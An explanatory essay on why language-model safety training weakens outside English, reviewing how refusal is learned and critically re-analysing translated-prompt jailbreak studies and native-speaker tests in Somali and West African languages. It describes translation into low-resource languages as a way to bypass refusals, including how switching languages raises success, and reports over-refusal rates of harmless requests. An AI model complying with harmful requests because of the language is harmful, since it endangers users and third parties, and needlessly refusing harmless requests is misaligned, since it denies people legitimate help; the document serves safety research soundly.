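# Why language model safety training weakens outside English, and who exposed it

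## How models are trained to refuse, and why mostly in English

Large language models produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. The companies that offer them to the public also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and to answer others with care, such as questions about suicide. Developers call this safety training. Most of the training examples are in English, but people use the models in many other languages. This leaves open whether a model that has learned to refuse in English also refuses in Bengali or Chinese.

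In 2023, safety training often worked less well outside English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reprints the harmlessness scores that Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT in October 2023, of 99.0 in English, 91.9 in Chinese and 62.6 in Bengali. The gap probably comes from how developers build a model and where the text comes from at each stage.

### The stage at which a model learns to refuse

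The first stage of training a model is pretraining. The developer gathers a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not consistently answer questions or refuse them.

The later stages supply the habits. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Contractors, about 40 of them, wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts to imitate such answers. This is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred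 answer $y_w$ and a less liked answer $y_l$, the reward model assigns each answer a score $r$, and the difference between the scores fixes the probability that a contractor would prefer $y_w$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for the contractors' rankings. Finally, the team had the model answer prompts from a set of 31,000 and used the reward model to score the answers. They then adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the fine-tuned version. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

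These steps teach a model whatever the written answers show and the rankings reward, whether or not that includes refusal. InstructGPT was trained mainly to be helpful, and Ouyang and colleagues let it comply with harmful requests and left refusal to later work. By 2023 developers were training models to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, took it as given that OpenAI had done this with GPT-4 and Anthropic with its Claude models. According to Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, companies usually run the reward procedure on safety-relevant examples, then have people try to provoke bad answers (red-teaming), and fix the problems they find with more training or with filters around the model.

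A model learns to refuse during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, from examples in which refusing is the better answer. If all those examples are in English, training never rewards the model for refusing in another language.

### Why the stages cover different languages

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the main source of pretraining text for most models, according to *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A model can therefore learn a language such as Bengali without any developer deciding that it should, as long as the archive contains enough pages in that language. Safety examples, however, have to be written and labeled by people, and a developer has to pay for that work.

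OpenAI reported in 2022 that the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of its largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. This computation was cheap compared with human supervision, which Ouyang and colleagues called "prohibitively expensive" to provide for every task. Their contractors were mostly English speakers, and over 96% of the data was English. They hoped for what researchers now call cross-lingual transfer, where behaviour learned from data in one language appears in another. InstructGPT showed some, following instructions in French, though it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. They gave a few hand-picked examples of this and no counts. Following instructions in more languages makes a model more useful, but it is no evidence that refusal transfers equally well, and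 a model that follows instructions in French but refuses only in English is less safe than one that understands no French.

The wages for labelling safety data outside English are modest for a large company. *PolyGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation tool, reports that 191 people earned 12 dollars an hour to check 50 items in each of 16 languages, with three people checking each item. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a Southeast Asian test set, used 50 students, paid 18 dollars an hour, to cover seven languages, with fifteen students for Thai and three for Filipino. Finding, testing and supervising the right people is harder, and has to be done again for each language. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, needed three native speakers per language and a coordinator for each group of three.

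Safety data can be made without people, but the alternatives have problems too. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out that machine translation of an English prompt doesn't add the local groups, events and slurs that would make it realistic, and that language models often refuse to translate or generate the material because it is harmful by design. The safety training of existing models therefore makes it harder to create safety data for new ones.

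Most safety data centres on English or Chinese, according to a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues, which is one reason not to expect safety training to work equally well in Chinese and Bengali. Of 24 top-ranked models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five reported safety training and red-teaming in several. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it. Datasets that advertise many languages can contain little data in any one of them. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French content of 20 datasets. They found that some content described as native writing was machine-translated from English, and they found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

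### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues called the resulting failure mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's abilities extend to some kind of input that its safety training does not reach. Their main example was a computer encoding of ordinary writing rather than a human language. Large models had apparently learned to read the encoding from web text, but safety examples in it probably did not exist. GPT-4 and Claude followed harmful instructions in the encoding that they refused in plain English. Earlier work had claimed that safety training generalizes across languages, and Wei and colleagues took their result as a reason for caution about how far it does. A few months later, Yong and colleagues explicitly identified low-resource languages as a case of mismatched generalization.

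Language fits the definition well, since in ordinary development a model learns other languages from web text, while English safety data leaves that ability unguarded. The definition also implies that the failure requires some competence in the language. A model that can barely write a language will mostly produce nonsense in it, which does little damage. Trouble should be worst in languages that a model has learned reasonably well but its safety training has skipped, and a language can become one of these as models improve.

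Wei and colleagues did not think bigger models would fix this by themselves, and argued that scaling may widen the mismatch unless developers extend safety training to the new abilities. Neuwinger and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They expect strong general ability and strong English safety training to improve safety in other languages too, but less so in languages with very little text, and least for harms specific to one culture, where recognizing the danger requires knowing a local fact.

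This explanation is still a hypothesis. Yong and colleagues said in 2023 that they had shown how translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards but not why, because OpenAI does not disclose how the model learned the languages they used. Testing the cause requires control over the training data, as in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models on refusals in 12 European languages.

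### How researchers measure it

Take an invented model and give it 200 harmful prompts in English, the same 200 in Bengali, and 100 harmless prompts in each language.

| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: refusals | 190 | 150 |
| Harmful prompts: harmful replies | 4 | 30 |
| Harmful prompts: incoherent or irrelevant replies | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts: declined | 5 | 12 |

The unsafe rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of replies to the test prompts that a judge labels harmful. Here it is 2% in English and 15% in Bengali. The refusal gap is the refusal rate in English minus the rate in the other language on matched harmful prompts, here 95% minus 75%, or 20 percentage points. Only 13 of those points come from extra harmful replies. The other seven come from extra nonsensical replies, so the refusal gap alone would overstate the danger.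 If a study excludes nonsensical replies from the count, the Bengali unsafe rate rises to 30 out of 180, or 17%.

The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests a model declines, is 5% in English and 12% in Bengali. It should be reported alongside the unsafe rate because a model that declined every request would have an unsafe rate of zero but be useless. Neuwinger and colleagues tested recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 harmful requests translated into 60 languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful replies to only 0.4% of the translated prompts, but it also declined 31.8% of the harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had the same rate of harmful replies but declined only 3.5% of harmless prompts. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

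Models are often less safe outside English, but the same test shows that the gap now depends heavily on the model. The rate of harmful replies from Olmo-3.1-32B, made by the Allen Institute for AI, rose from zero on the original English prompts to 13.7% on the translated ones, while the rate for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. The translated prompts also change some details of the originals, so language is not the only difference between the two sets.

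English-centred training can also make a model less useful in other languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures this loss as the share of comparisons in which a model without safety training replies better than its safety-trained counterpart. The loss falls mostly on users of languages other than English, and the paper attributes much of it to training recipes designed primarily around English. Speakers of a neglected language may therefore get both more harmful answers and less help.

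With thousands of replies in dozens of languages to check, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that labels replies as safe or unsafe. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4, and its labels agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But both GPT-4 and the human labellers read English machine translations of the replies, so the figure doesn't account for anything lost in translation.

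### What counts as a low-resource language

Researchers classify languages as high-, medium- or low-resource by how much data exists for them, but they draw the lines differently. Deng and colleagues used a language's share of Common Crawl, with high above 1%, medium between 0.1% and 1%, and low below 0.1%. Yong and colleagues used a 2020 taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues, which is based on both labelled and unlabelled data.

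| Language | Deng and colleagues | Yong and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | high | high |
| Arabic | medium | high |
| Thai | medium | medium |
| Bengali | low | medium |

Swahili is low-resource by its share of Common Crawl, but Onuoha and colleagues class it as medium-resource because it has more datasets than Hausa. These labels don't reflect how many people speak a language. Deng and colleagues, for example, cite a figure of some 285 million native speakers for Bengali.

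It is safer to compare studies language by language than by their averages for "low-resource languages". One study's average may include languages that another study puts in a different group, and the groups are small. Deng and colleagues' main test had three low-resource languages, and Bengali had by far the highest unsafe rate of the three for ChatGPT.

### Two different harms

Deng and colleagues distinguish people who encounter unsafe output by accident from people who seek it out. Their example of the first is a question from someone who wants to hide self-harm. ChatGPT declined to help in English and Chinese but gave unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili. The person at risk is the one asking, who wrote in their own language and had no way of knowing that an English speaker would have received a safer answer. Yong and colleagues count about 1.2 billion speakers of low-resource languages.

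The other case is a person who chooses a language because the model refuses less in it. This person doesn't need to speak the language, since translation tools are cheap. Weak safety training in Zulu, for example, can also harm people who don't speak Zulu.

The two harms have to be measured differently. A Bengali speaker's risk depends on how often the model gives unsafe answers in Bengali to the kinds of questions Bengali speakers ask. Someone who switches languages to get a harmful answer needs only one language to work. If a model gives harmful replies to 5% of prompts in each of six languages, and to different prompts each time, each speaker faces a rate of 5%, but someone who can switch languages can get a harmful reply to 30% of the prompts. The quality of the answer also affects the two harms differently, because vague or garbled instructions are of little use to someone planning a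 crime, while one careless sentence can hurt a person in distress.

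## Translated-prompt tests: three studies of October 2023

The most direct way to check whether a model refuses less often in another language is to translate a set of harmful prompts and count the unsafe replies in each language. Three teams published tests of this kind in October 2023. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so the rates they found are out of date. But people still cite those rates, sometimes overstating them, and they were the first numbers for several of the languages tested.

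### The three designs

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the largest test, XSafety. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, 200 for each of 14 kinds of risk. Thirteen of the 14 sets come from a Chinese benchmark in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the last contains English multiple-choice questions about physical dangers. Wang's team removed prompts tied to China and ran the rest through Google Translate. Professional translators then corrected the output in two rounds, changing 15.5% in the first and 3.4% in the second. They also adapted sentences that would not count as harmful in the target culture.

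XSafety tested ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2, Meta's Llama 2 chat model and Vicuna, an open model trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT also read each reply, translated into English by Google Translate, and judged it safe or unsafe. For the multiple-choice questions, the team checked the answers instead.

Yong and colleagues tested only GPT-4. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 instructions in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests in English, into 12 languages. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English, and people sorted them into bypasses, rejections and unclear replies. A reply counted as a bypass if it encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one step towards it, which is a low bar. One of their published examples is a reply in Zulu that recommends a VPN to someone trying to get around government censorship.

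Deng and colleagues put more effort into translation and used fewer prompts. Their test, MultiJail, has 315 prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-teaming dataset that Anthropic had released. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The main models tested were ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 also labelled the translated replies as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or off topic).

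### What they found

ChatGPT's replies on XSafety were unsafe 1.0% of the time in English, 8.1% in Chinese and 37.4% in Bengali. (The harmlessness scores given earlier come from this test.) The other three models started from worse English rates, between 6.0% and 14.6%, and all of them did worse still in every other language they supported. Four languages appear in all three tests:

| Unsafe rate (%) | XSafety, ChatGPT | MultiJail, ChatGPT | MultiJail, GPT-4 | AdvBench, GPT-4 |
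|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chinese | 8.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Arabic | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 13.3 |

The two GPT-4 columns are reassuringly close, given that the teams used different prompts, translators and judges. But the rates aren't close in every language. In Thai, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 5.1% on MultiJail and 10.4% on AdvBench.

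Harmful replies were most common in the languages with the least data. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 53% of the AdvBench prompts in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. On MultiJail, ChatGPT gave harmful replies to an average of 4.34% of prompts in the high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), 11.32% in the medium-resource ones and 14.92% in the low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones.

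For ChatGPT, that conclusion depends heavily on Bengali. Swahili and Javanese, the other two low-resource languages, average 8.3%, below the medium-resource average, and the Swahili rate is the same as the Vietnamese rate. GPT-4 fits the pattern better, since it did worse in each of the three low-resource languages than in any of the other six. In XSafety, ChatGPT was unsafe more often in German (14.7%) and French (13.7%) than in Chinese, although the pretraining text of the earlier GPT-3 had more than ten times as much German or French as Chinese. The amount of text in a language only roughly predicts the unsafe rate.

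The subject of the request also matters. Yong and colleagues found that safety was weakest in low-resource languages on every topic except child sexual abuse material, where the medium-resource group did equally badly because GPT-4 complied with many such prompts in Thai. On MultiJail, ChatGPT was also weak on particular combinations of language and topic, such as questions about weapons in Bengali. A model's average result in a language can therefore be a poor guide to how it handles any one topic.

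When Deng and colleagues combined their prompts with a known English jailbreak text, the rate of unsafe responses rose steeply in every language, including English, and the differences among the other languages mostly disappeared.

### The 79% figure

The best-known figure from these papers is that GPT-4 helped with harmful requests in low-resource languages 79% of the time, which is how Yong and colleagues put it in their abstract. They ran each of the 520 prompts in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of the four replies was a bypass, which happened for 411 prompts.

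This is a union. Write $A_{\ell}$ for the set of prompts that drew a harmful reply in language $\ell$. The rate for one language is $|A_{\ell}|/520$, and the combined rate is

$$\frac{|A_{\text{Zulu}} \cup A_{\text{Gaelic}} \cup A_{\text{Hmong}} \cup A_{\text{Guarani}}|}{520}$$

A union is never smaller than its largest member, and adding a language can only raise it or leave it where it is. The four separate rates were 53%, 43%, 29% and 16%, which average 35%. If failing in one language had no bearing on failing in another, the union would come to

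$$1-(1-0.53)(1-0.43)(1-0.29)(1-0.16)\approx 0.84$$

The actual 79% is not far below that. GPT-4 mostly failed on different prompts in different languages, so trying several languages worked much more often than trying one.

The 79% is a fair measure of how often someone willing to switch languages could succeed, but someone using only Guarani would have succeeded 16% of the time. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which introduces a test set for Albanian, repeats the 79% as the share of the time that translation into low-resource languages got past GPT-4, without mentioning that it combines four attempts. The comparison with other attacks has the same flaw. Yong and colleagues called translation as good as or better than the leading jailbreaks, but the best English jailbreak text they ran reached 56% with one attempt per prompt. The comparable figure for translation is Zulu's 53%, which is still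 remarkable for a method that needs only a free translation tool.

On MultiJail, ChatGPT gave an unsafe reply in at least one language to 45% of the prompts and GPT-4 to 27%, while their average rates of unsafe replies outside English were 10% and 6%.

### Was the weakening in Chinese real?

GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 276 prompts in Zulu and 5 in English, a difference that is clear without a statistical test. The Chinese results are harder to judge. Most of the rates are so low that it helps to convert them back into numbers of replies.

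| Test and model | Prompts | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Chinese | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, ChatGPT | 315 | 2 | 7 | 18% |
| MultiJail, GPT-4 | 315 | 3 | 11 | 6% |
| AdvBench, GPT-4 | 520 | 5 | 14 | 6% |
| XSafety, ChatGPT | 2,800 | about 28 | about 227 | far below 1% |

The last column assumes that the model was equally safe in both languages, so that each unsafe reply was as likely to turn up in one as in the other, and asks how often luck would divide them at least this unevenly. For GPT-4 on MultiJail, with 14 unsafe replies, this is the chance that 14 coin tosses split 11 to 3 or worse, in either direction:

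$$2\sum_{k=11}^{14}\binom{14}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14}\approx 0.057$$

This is a little too cautious, because the same prompts appear in both languages. If every prompt that failed in English also failed in Chinese, those pairs would cancel out, and the chances in the first three rows would drop to 6%, 0.8% and 0.4%. The published rates don't show how many prompts failed in both languages, so the right values are somewhere between these and the ones in the table.

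Individually, the small comparisons are only suggestive, since seven replies against two could easily be luck. They are stronger together. Both tests of GPT-4 used the June 2023 version and set it to choose the most likely word every time. Combined, they gave 25 unsafe replies in Chinese and 8 in English out of 835 prompts, a split that luck would produce about once in 200 tries. Deng and colleagues also ran ChatGPT three more times with some randomness in its choice of words. The unsafe rate averaged 4.0% in Chinese and 0.4% in English, or about 13 replies against 1. The gap widened, but the change of setting also nearly doubled the Chinese count, so the 2.2% is only a rough figure.

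Both OpenAI models were probably slightly less safe in Chinese than in English in 2023, giving roughly two to four more unsafe replies per hundred prompts. Not every high-resource language had this problem. On AdvBench, GPT-4 gave three harmful replies in Italian, fewer than in English.

### Why XSafety's gap is larger

XSafety, with 227 against 28, looks like much stronger evidence. It used the same version of ChatGPT as MultiJail, with the randomness turned down in the same way, so the model can't explain why its Chinese rate is almost four times as high. The difference must come from the prompts, the judge or both.

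Wang and colleagues had people check 1,400 of the judge's labels across all ten languages, and 88.5% were right. At that rate, about 320 of the 2,800 Chinese labels would be wrong, more than the total number of replies the judge called unsafe. This error rate doesn't invalidate the result, because the judge flagged only 28 English replies. If it had raised false alarms equally often in both languages, the English rate would have gone up too, so the gap could be an artefact only if the judge was worse in Chinese.

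It was somewhat worse. In a second check, two annotators relabelled about 250 of ChatGPT's replies in each of eight languages, from five of the 14 risk categories. They marked 2.3% of the English replies and 5.8% of the Chinese replies as unsafe, compared with the judge's 2.0% and 7.0%. Their labels reduce the gap between the two languages from 5 points to 3.5, close to the gap in MultiJail's repeated runs. That is a difference between roughly 6 unsafe replies in English and 14 or 15 in Chinese.

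The judge and the annotators also agreed more closely on the totals than on individual replies. In Chinese they disagreed on 8.4% of replies, or about 21. Given the two totals, about 12 of these were false alarms and 9 were misses, so the annotators thought most of the Chinese replies that the judge had flagged were safe. The English figures are inconsistent. If the judge flagged 2.0% of replies and the annotators 2.3%, they can't have disagreed on more than 4.3%, but the reported accuracy of 94.8% implies 5.2%. These discrepancies are a reason to treat XSafety's rates as approximate.

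Labelling is difficult partly because many of the prompts are mild. Some are blunt requests for help with a crime, but others are a remark about jumping queues, a request for a joke about feminism, or a statement that life has no meaning. Refusing is not obviously the right response to the milder prompts, and whether a reply is safe depends on its tone. Wang and colleagues tried other judges and got very different results. Annotators found 7.7% of ChatGPT's replies unsafe, while Gemini flagged 44.8% and Claude 3 flagged 85.1%.

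*SC-Safety* (2023), a harder Chinese test that uses conversations of several turns, criticizes existing Chinese safety tests as too easy because most models easily score above 95%. Sun and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied most of XSafety's prompts, rated a slightly earlier ChatGPT 98.4% safe in Chinese, with InstructGPT as the judge. That is an unsafe rate of 1.6%, compared with the 8.1% that Wang and colleagues found on much the same kind of prompts. Among other differences, Wang and colleagues dropped politically sensitive topics, on which ChatGPT had done badly, and added the multiple-choice questions. Still, changing the judge, the model version and the selection of prompts moved the Chinese rate about as far as changing the language did.

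Mildness can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should also raise the unsafe rate in English, and ChatGPT's English rate was about the same on XSafety as on MultiJail. Something would have to make the prompts harder in Chinese in particular. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues paid the crowd-workers who wrote them double for each prompt that drew an unsafe reply. The workers wrote in Chinese, so they had a reason to look for Chinese wordings that worked, and translating a prompt into English keeps its meaning but may lose whatever made it work.

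Another possible explanation is that some of the categories measure failures other than agreeing to help with a crime. ChatGPT had its highest unsafe rate on the multiple-choice set, where a wrong answer shows that the model misjudged a physical danger. Those wrong answers could reflect weaker understanding of Chinese more than weaker safety training. The second highest rate was on prompts that tell the model to ignore a question and repeat a given sentence, for example that junk food is healthy.

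The other tests may be biased in a different way. Wang and colleagues avoided prompts published by OpenAI and Anthropic because developers might already have trained their models on them. MultiJail consists entirely of such prompts, originally written in English. If ChatGPT's safety training included some of them, its near-perfect English score overstates its safety in English, and every gap between that score and its score in another language is too large.

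The milder, mostly Chinese prompts probably account for part of XSafety's larger gap, but Wang and colleagues made no comparison that would show how much. Their best evidence on Chinese comes from a different model, Llama 2. Annotators found 16.0% of its replies unsafe in English and 40.3% in Chinese, or about 40 replies against 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Even this result depends on the prompts. On MultiJail, a small version of Llama 2 gave unsafe replies to two English prompts and nine Chinese ones.

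### Errors in translation

In a translated test, any difference in results between two languages might come from the translation. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, although Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97% when they checked their sample. One request about hot-wiring a car had become a request about warming a car up. The English originals have flaws too. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details.

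Translation quality doesn't seem to matter much on average. When Deng and colleagues repeated their ChatGPT test with machine translations, the average unsafe rate outside English rose from 10.2% to 11.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in a given language than expected. But bad translations were over-represented among the most extreme cases, including six severe mistranslations. Six bad prompts have little effect in a set of thousands, but one or two could noticeably change a total as small as the seven unsafe replies in Chinese.

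XSafety has an advantage here that its authors don't mention. For 13 of its 14 categories, Chinese is the original language, so errors in translating into Chinese can't explain why ChatGPT did worse in it. (Errors in translating into English could still have made the English prompts easier to handle.)

Even a correct translation can read strangely. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which grew out of a multilingual testing exercise, gives the example of translated prompts that keep English names and so mix two languages. It recommends rewriting prompts for each language where possible, but acknowledges that rewritten prompts are hard to compare with one another. Translation also limits a test to the harms that its original authors thought of. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) makes this objection to translated tests in general, but wrongly describes XSafety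 as a translation from English. XSafety mostly tests what Chinese crowd-workers considered dangerous. In recent tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, prompts adapted to a place and culture exposed failures that translated versions missed.

### Replies that make no sense

How safe GPT-4 appears in Hmong depends on how incoherent replies are counted. It gave harmful replies to 29% of the prompts, so by unsafe rate Hmong looks much safer than Zulu. But it refused only 4.6% of them, and the remaining 67% of replies were unclear. Sometimes GPT-4 repeated phrases or produced nonsense, and sometimes it named the language and translated the request into English. It also misread requests, taking a computer script for a play. Among the clear replies, 86% were harmful in Hmong, against 76% in Zulu. Safety training had barely any visible effect in Hmong, and most of the requests failed because GPT-4 handled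 the language poorly.

Of the models that Deng and colleagues tested, Llama 2's chat model had the lowest average unsafe rate outside English, at 2.8%. But 22% of its replies were invalid (41% in Bengali), so the researchers thought it impossible to tell how much of the low rate was real safety.

XSafety has no category for incoherent replies, since the judge could answer only yes or no. Wang and colleagues argued that ChatGPT wrote coherently in all ten languages, including Bengali, but on MultiJail, 8% of ChatGPT's Bengali replies were invalid. Yong and colleagues did separate unclear replies, but they counted it as a refusal when GPT-4 answered that it didn't understand the language. Counting those answers as refusals is defensible for measuring danger, but it makes safety training look more effective than it was.

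All three teams also judged the replies in English translation. Deng and colleagues thought the translations were good enough, because telling a refusal from a set of instructions doesn't require elegant English. This is plausible for Chinese or Italian. For Hmong or Guarani, where machine translation is weaker, a nonsensical English text could result from GPT-4's own errors, a faulty translation of its reply, or a faulty translation of the original prompt. Yong and colleagues didn't try to separate these possibilities, and suggested that others repeat the test with prompts written by native speakers.

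### Causes

These studies compared finished models, so they can't show that doing safety training mainly in English caused the gaps. The rate of unsafe responses could also be higher in Bengali because the model missed the harmful meaning of some sentences, or because certain prompts were harder in Bengali.

Among the open models tested on MultiJail, Vicuna, which had no specific safety tuning, gave unsafe replies to 57% of the English prompts and only 15% of the Chinese ones. This reversal of the usual order fits the idea that models are safer in English because of safety training in English, but on XSafety Vicuna was slightly safer in English. On MultiJail, SeaLLM-v2, which its developers had tuned for Southeast Asian languages, had lower unsafe rates than ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, and a rate of 26% in Bengali, which was not among those languages. This comparison,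 too, is between models that differ in many ways at once.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate some of the explanations statistically. They borrowed a method from educational testing, where the problem is to tell a weak pupil from a hard question. The probability that model $j$ replies safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

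where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The first pair of terms describes the model: $\theta_j$ is how safe it is in general, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in this language. The others describe the test. $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is in English, $\gamma_L$ is a difficulty that all prompts share in the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ is whatever extra difficulty this one prompt has in this one language, for instance because of a mistranslation. $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

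The main results in 2023 came from one to four models and a single reply per prompt, which is far too little to tell a weakness of the model from a quirk of the prompt. Separating the two takes many models and repeated replies. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran MultiJail on 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million replies.

Their results also show that the 2023 pattern no longer holds generally. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including every configuration of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek's model, and two of the five for Claude. (The 61 count the same model several times at different levels of randomness, so this is fewer than 22 separate models.) Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones, though Bengali had been ChatGPT's worst language in 2023. Only about 2% of Grok's replies showed a failure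 to understand the prompt, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's models still often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

A smaller rerun of XSafety gave a similar result, with 22 of 53 configurations least safe in English, though not all the same ones. Zhang and colleagues don't know why the order has reversed, but they suggest that some developers may have aimed for a different balance between helpfulness and safety. If so, the size and even the direction of the gap would depend on how each company trains its models.

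## Tests with native speakers and local prompts, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 tests relied on translated prompts and did not show whether newer models would have the same gap. In 2026 several researchers had native speakers write or adapt prompts, correct translations and read replies in the original language. The researchers report some very large drops in refusals, but these drops involve fewer harmful replies than one might expect.

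### Fewer refusals in Somali, and mostly nonsense instead

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026), a native Somali speaker, took 100 harmful English prompts from two public test sets, checked a Somali translation of each, and gave both versions to four small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the replies into refusals, harmful replies and unclear replies (empty, incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language). Each model received 100 prompts per language, so the counts below are also percentages.

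| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Refusal gap (95% interval) | Harmful, English | Harmful, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 (88–98) | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 78 (68–87) | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 71 (61–80) | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 (31–50) | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Dahir calculated the intervals by repeating the same step 10,000 times: drawing 100 prompt pairs at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap. Each interval holds the middle 95% of the results. Even Gemma's lower limit is 31 points, so an unlucky choice of prompts can't explain the drop in refusals.

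Harmful replies rose much less, from 21 of 400 in English to 30 of 400 in Somali. Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, gave far fewer in Somali than in English. Llama and Gemma got worse, giving no harmful replies in English but 12 and 10 in Somali. Chance alone would produce a 12-to-0 split about once in 2,000 tries and a 10-to-0 split about once in 500.

Most of the Somali replies were unclear, and a control test suggests why. Dahir asked the same models 50 harmless questions in Somali and found 32% of Gemma's answers helpful, 2% of Llama's and Aya's, and none of Qwen's. Three of the four models could barely use the language. Someone asking them for help with a crime would mostly have received nonsense, and so would someone asking for help with homework. (Aya also declined 34% of the harmless requests, against 5% of the harmful ones, so either its refusals had little to do with danger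 or the two sets of labels followed different standards. Claude labelled one set and Dahir the other.)

Gemma is the more worrying model because it is the best at Somali. It refused most often, but it also wrote all nine harmful replies that were coherent Somali passages. The other 21 harmful replies were short assertions, broken Somali or technical text full of code, which may still be useful to an attacker. Mismatched generalization would predict this. Four models are too few to establish the pattern, but the other three could become more dangerous in Somali by getting better at it.

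The labels are probably good enough for these conclusions. Claude would not label 34 of the 800 replies, so Dahir labelled those by hand. Dahir also checked a sample of 74 of Claude's labels and agreed with all of them, but could see the labels while checking. Only six of the 74 replies were harmful, so the check is weakest for the harmful label, which matters most.

### Recognizing a refusal

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reported a similar drop in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more alarming result because the model is much more capable. The test has 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages, each paired with an English request for the same kind of thing. In January 2026 the model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers.

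With 14 requests, 90% against 35% is about 13 refusals against 5, and luck would rarely produce so wide a difference. The order of the four languages is another matter. Faruna takes it as a sign that refusal weakens as a language's presence in training data shrinks, but Yoruba and Igala differ by only about three requests. (The paper also expresses the drop as "Refusal Centroid Drift", defined as one minus the ratio of the two refusal rates. That would be 0.61 for Igala. The published 0.55 is the plain difference between the rates, so these figures are ordinary refusal gaps.)

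The bigger problem is that a program identified refusals by searching each reply for English phrases such as "I cannot". It also counted any reply under 20 words as a refusal. If Gemini refused entirely in Yoruba and used 20 words or more, the program would have recorded compliance. Faruna acknowledges this weakness, which probably inflates the gaps by an unknown amount. Four published descriptions of harmful replies, one per language, show that the model did sometimes comply.

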